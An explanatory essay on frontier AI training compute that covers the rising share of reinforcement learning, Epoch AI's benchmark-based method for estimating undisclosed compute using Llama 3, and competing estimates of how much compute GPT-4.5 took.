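Much of the recent growth in training compute went into reinforcement learning, which the usual formula leaves out. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pre-training compute about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and developers have increased it little since, apart from a further tenfold increase for GPT-4.5.

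Epoch AI estimates that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. That fits Llama 3.1 405B, whose post-training probably took 0.5% to 3% as much compute as its pre-training. Then, around September 2024, developers found ways to make reinforcement learning work well at larger scale, and reasoning models followed.

When post-training is only 1% of the total, tripling it adds 2% to the cost of a run. Epoch AI judged that this could help at least as much as tripling pre-training, which would almost triple the cost. It estimated that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had used $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the factor of 10 a rough estimate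 from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

This helps explain why OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time and spare chips to run the experiments needed to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it scaled them up on a smaller one. OpenAI's total compute use still grew. Its spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but much of that paid for experiments, which do not count toward any released model's training total.

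Gains that take so little compute cannot last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and the next tenfold increase would raise the compute for the whole run more than fivefold. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that this pace could not continue for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

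xAI went further than most. It spent 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. If Grok 3's share was about 1% of pre-training, Grok 4's was about 10%, which is consistent with the small gap between Epoch AI's totals for the two models. But a slide from the Grok 4 launch could also mean that the two stages took equal amounts of compute, in which case the true total would be larger.

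Epoch AI also estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time, about eight times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, and cost $490 million. To complete 5×10^26 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to average 57% of their 16-bit peak speed. That is above the usual range even for pre-training, and reinforcement learning normally reaches a lower percentage. Unless xAI trained with 8-bit numbers, either the estimate of hours is too low or the FLOP total is too high. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

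Totals in FLOP also understate how many chips reinforcement learning takes up, because chips are less busy during it than during pretraining. At the midpoints of the utilisation ranges that Epoch AI assumed, each FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. A developer that divided its chip time equally between the two would record only a third of its FLOP as reinforcement learning. When developers move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, their totals can fall even though they are using as much hardware as before.

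Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis wrote in January that major gains in ability were still coming from more reinforcement learning, while developers mainly optimised pre-training. tmychow expected larger pre-training runs to return, for two commercial reasons. Using reinforcement learning to train a model on every kind of task its customers need is expensive, and improving one skill can weaken others. Long chains of reasoning are also costly to generate, so at some point a larger model that needs fewer steps becomes cheaper to run. Meta described the base models for Muse Wonder as "larger", which is consistent with this prediction.

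### Estimating undisclosed compute from Llama 3

When a developer publishes no training details, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. This method depends heavily on what Meta disclosed about Llama 3.

To estimate a model's undisclosed training compute, Epoch AI first collects scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA for models whose compute is known. It then fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. Finally, it finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks.

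Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores is difficult because training methods improve. If an old model needed 4×10^25 FLOP to score 80% on a test and newer methods need only 10^25, a curve that included the old model would overestimate the compute of a new model with the same score. Epoch AI therefore fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone and discarded any other model that scored lower than this curve predicted for its compute. It kept only models at least as efficient as Llama 3 because it expected the models whose compute it wanted to estimate, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be more efficient too.

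The method cannot distinguish a large model from an efficient one. Epoch AI did not use it for reasoning models, which do much of their computation when answering. Epoch AI also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, because better techniques available by the time of the model's release would have made its compute look larger than it was.

Epoch AI tested the method's accuracy by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute as if the developers had disclosed nothing. The results include models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

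| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, left out alone | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole family left out | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole family left out | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
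| Llama 3.1 405B, whole family left out | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest errors probably reflect differences in how efficiently the models used compute. DeepSeek-V2 scored as well as a typical model trained with nearly five times its compute. Llama 3.1 8B scored like a model trained with half its compute because Meta had trained it far past its compute-optimal point. The 70B model's high estimate may be partly due to training data generated by the 405B model, but the 8B model was also trained on such data.

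Llama 3.1 405B matters most in this test because it is the only model above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are all above that level, and without the 405B model they would depend on extending curves well beyond most of the data. The close result when Epoch AI left out the whole family is encouraging, but it is a single case.

An error of this size can greatly change an estimated growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, the same as the 405B model. That implies OpenAI's training compute had grown about 1.7 times a year since GPT-4. If the estimate is 2.2 times too high, compute shrank by 15% a year, and if it is 2.2 times too low, compute more than tripled each year.

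tmychow used Llama 3 differently, as a natural experiment. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within about eight months. tmychow assumed that Meta's methods changed little in that time, so that the differences in scores mostly reflected differences in pre-training compute, and fitted a trend to them. At ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

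The assumption is doubtful because Llama 3.3 70B scored 9 points higher on MATH than Llama 3.1 70B, apparently with the same pre-training, and Meta's smaller models learned from the largest. Both would distort the trend. tmychow also tried a version that allowed for fourfold efficiency gains each year and got similar results.

### The cost of non-disclosure: GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP, a figure Epoch appears to have estimated from benchmark scores. Other evidence suggests the training run was much larger.

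Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to GPT-4.5, wrote that it "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4", according to Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, 2.1×10^25 FLOP, by 10 gives 2.1×10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5. tmychow also uses the factor of 10 but puts GPT-4 at 2.5×10^25 FLOP, which gives 2.5×10^26 FLOP.

The hardware suggests a similar figure. In a breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. In the middle of both ranges, 70,000 chips run for about 128 days. At 40% utilisation, the total is:

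70,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 1.1×10^7 seconds ≈ 3×10^26 FLOP

The estimate ranges from 9×10^25 FLOP, with the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 30% utilisation, to 7×10^26 FLOP, with the largest cluster, the longest run and 50% utilisation. The list's figure of 6.4×10^25 FLOP implies utilisation of only about 21% even with the smallest cluster and shortest run, and about 8% with the middle values.

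| Basis for the estimate | GPT-4.5's compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list | 6.4×10^25 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Karpathy's factor of 10 | 2.1×10^26 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Cluster size and duration | 3×10^26 | 14 | 3.9 |

OpenAI's growth since GPT-4 was therefore either close to Meta's or more than twice as fast, depending on the source. On the list, Behemoth took nearly as much compute as GPT-4.5, but by the other estimates GPT-4.5 took four to six times as much as Behemoth. The choice of source also affects which model first passed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's forecast of model counts lists Grok 3 as the first in its data, but its spending analysis puts the end of GPT-4.5's training around September 2024, five months before Grok 3 came out.

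The low figure may partly result from how Epoch AI built its curves. Epoch AI kept efficient models for reference, and these need less compute for a given score than a model on tmychow's Llama 3 trend. If GPT-4.5 was about as efficient as Llama 3, the curves would assign it too little compute, even if every score was accurate. The best models had also nearly saturated the tests, so a large increase in compute could have raised their scores very little.

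The uncertainty about GPT-4.5's training compute matters because critics have cited the model as evidence that larger pre-training runs are no longer worthwhile. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If GPT-4.5 took only three times GPT-4's compute, scaling laws would predict its modest gains. If it took 14 times as much, the same gains are more disappointing, although tmychow's analysis suggests that they were still on trend at ten times. OpenAI could settle the size of the run by publishing the number of active parameters and training tokens.
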